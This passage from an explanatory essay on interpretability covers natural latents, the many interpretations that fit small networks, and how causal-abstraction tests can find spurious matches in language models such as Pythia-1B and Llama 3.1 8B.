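For answering questions, that may be enough. If someone asks whether a manual is easy to understand, the relevant platitudes are that readers finish an easy manual quickly and make few mistakes afterwards. The machine can look for what fills this role in its model of readers, even if nothing is easy or hard for the machine itself. This doesn't settle how long the translation would be, which is the main point on which Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree.

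### When one model's concept is recoverable from another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when translation is possible. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Suppose someone fills two cups from a pot of tea whose temperature is 60, 70 or 80 °C depending on the day, and nothing else connects the cups. Let $X_1$ be the full state of the first cup, including where the tea leaves are floating, and $X_2$ the full state of the second. Alice's model explains the cups with a latent $\Lambda$, the temperature of the pot.

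Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

In words, once we know the temperature, examining one cup tells us nothing more about the other. The second is redundancy:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

This means that we can work out the temperature from either cup alone.

Suppose Bob has a different model that assigns the same probabilities to the states of the cups as Alice's does. His latent also satisfies mediation but is otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

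Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two cups, so it must contain all the information they share. We can learn the temperature from either cup, so the temperature is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Bob may track every molecule in the first cup and have no entry for temperature, but we can calculate the temperature from what he tracks.

To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Alice's latent were the temperature and the position of a leaf in the first cup. It would still satisfy mediation. But Bob might use the full state of the second cup as his latent, and nobody could recover the leaf's position from that.

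Redundancy also helps us choose between candidates for "lightning". Let $X_1$ be the flash and $X_2$ the thunder. We can usually infer a discharge from either one, but neither shows whether an earlier discharge hit the same place. So Alice couldn't be sure of recovering "first strike" from another model of flashes and thunder.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeating this with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree. On average, seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. Anything that accounts for the connection between the batches, such as the coin's bias, therefore leaves at most $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits of uncertainty about the first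 result.

Natural latents don't always exist, and Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. They also have to work out which word goes with which latent, and platitudes could help with that. More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit how long the translation is. Bob's model could contain the temperature in an encrypted form that would take centuries to decode, and the temperature would still be a function of his latent. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky.

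Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) acknowledges that natural latents reveal much more about what information a model has to pass around than about how to represent it. Still, the case for naturalness is strong for words like "hot". Each collision between molecules in a gas increases any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person. A critic of the plan replied that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, a possibility the gas example does not address.

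### How many explanations fit one network

Even if the translation is short and the network has learned a suitable feature, we still have to find it, and more than one reading of the network may pass our tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check the possibilities exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute this in steps. One is to check that at least one input is on and then that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

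They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, in every way consistent with its activity. This gave about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two step-by-step procedures and looking for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the same effect as changing a step in the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

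Lewis thought that a complete account of a mechanism would probably show that only one set of states obeyed its rules. But Méloux and colleagues had a complete account of a neural network, and tens of thousands of interpretations fit it. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation probably won't solve this, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

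Training a network on several tasks together reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Large models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations, but nobody has shown this. Having several explanations also matters more for some questions than others. They all predict the same outputs, but they differ on whether the network ever computes that both inputs are on, and searching for latent knowledge involves questions of this second kind.

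### Matching anything to anything

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined a common test of whether a network carries out a procedure. The test uses a map that rearranges the network's activity so that a separate part represents each step of the procedure. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the part for one step from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as it would under the procedure.

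Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any procedure passes this test on any network that meets five fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activity, that the activity in each layer could produce any output, and that the network solves the task. This is the same problem Newman raised for purely structural claims.

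The same thing happened in practice when a network couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible map, a sensible procedure for this task matched language models with random, untrained settings 100% of the time, so the match clearly came from the map.

Two limits made the results more informative. When the map could only rotate the activity, a linear operation, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the trained model. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Requiring a map to work on new cases therefore excludes some maps that have only memorised the answers.

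Both limits have drawbacks. Networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly, so a linear search may miss them, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction in general. Requiring linear maps assumes something about what is natural for a network.

### Spurious matches with simple maps

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the test finds a connection that the network doesn't use. Pythia-1B, a small language model, represents whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. It also has a direction in its activity that makes the next verb singular or plural. In English, the subject's gender doesn't affect the verb, but a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could link the two. Copying the "woman" part of one sentence's representation into another's then made the model favour plural verbs, as if it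 followed the rule "the man is, the woman are".

To see what went wrong, suppose an engineer looks at the lamp on one ticket gate and sets the latch on another by hand to match. The second latch will behave as though the first gate's lamp controlled it, but only because the engineer matched them.

The same thing happened with a feature more plausible than a made-up rule of grammar. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one, and researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for this. The more flexible map found one that passed the test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the part of the activity that the feature occupied, and the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using the feature, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate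 for a missing part.

They also compared where inputs lie with where they would have to lie to produce each output. For a genuine feature, which tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, the singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs. For the spurious features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. This comparison and the deletion test both check whether the network uses a feature in normal operation, the requirement Hänni wondered about adding.

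Other recent work allows that several maps may survive and looks for what they have in common. Data often determine a group of hidden variables but not how to separate the variables within it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) studies whether a simple causal description of a system remains valid under all the rearrangements that the data leave open. If it does, we can use the description without choosing among the rearrangements, much as a machine can say that the cat is asleep without deciding exactly which molecules belong to the cat.
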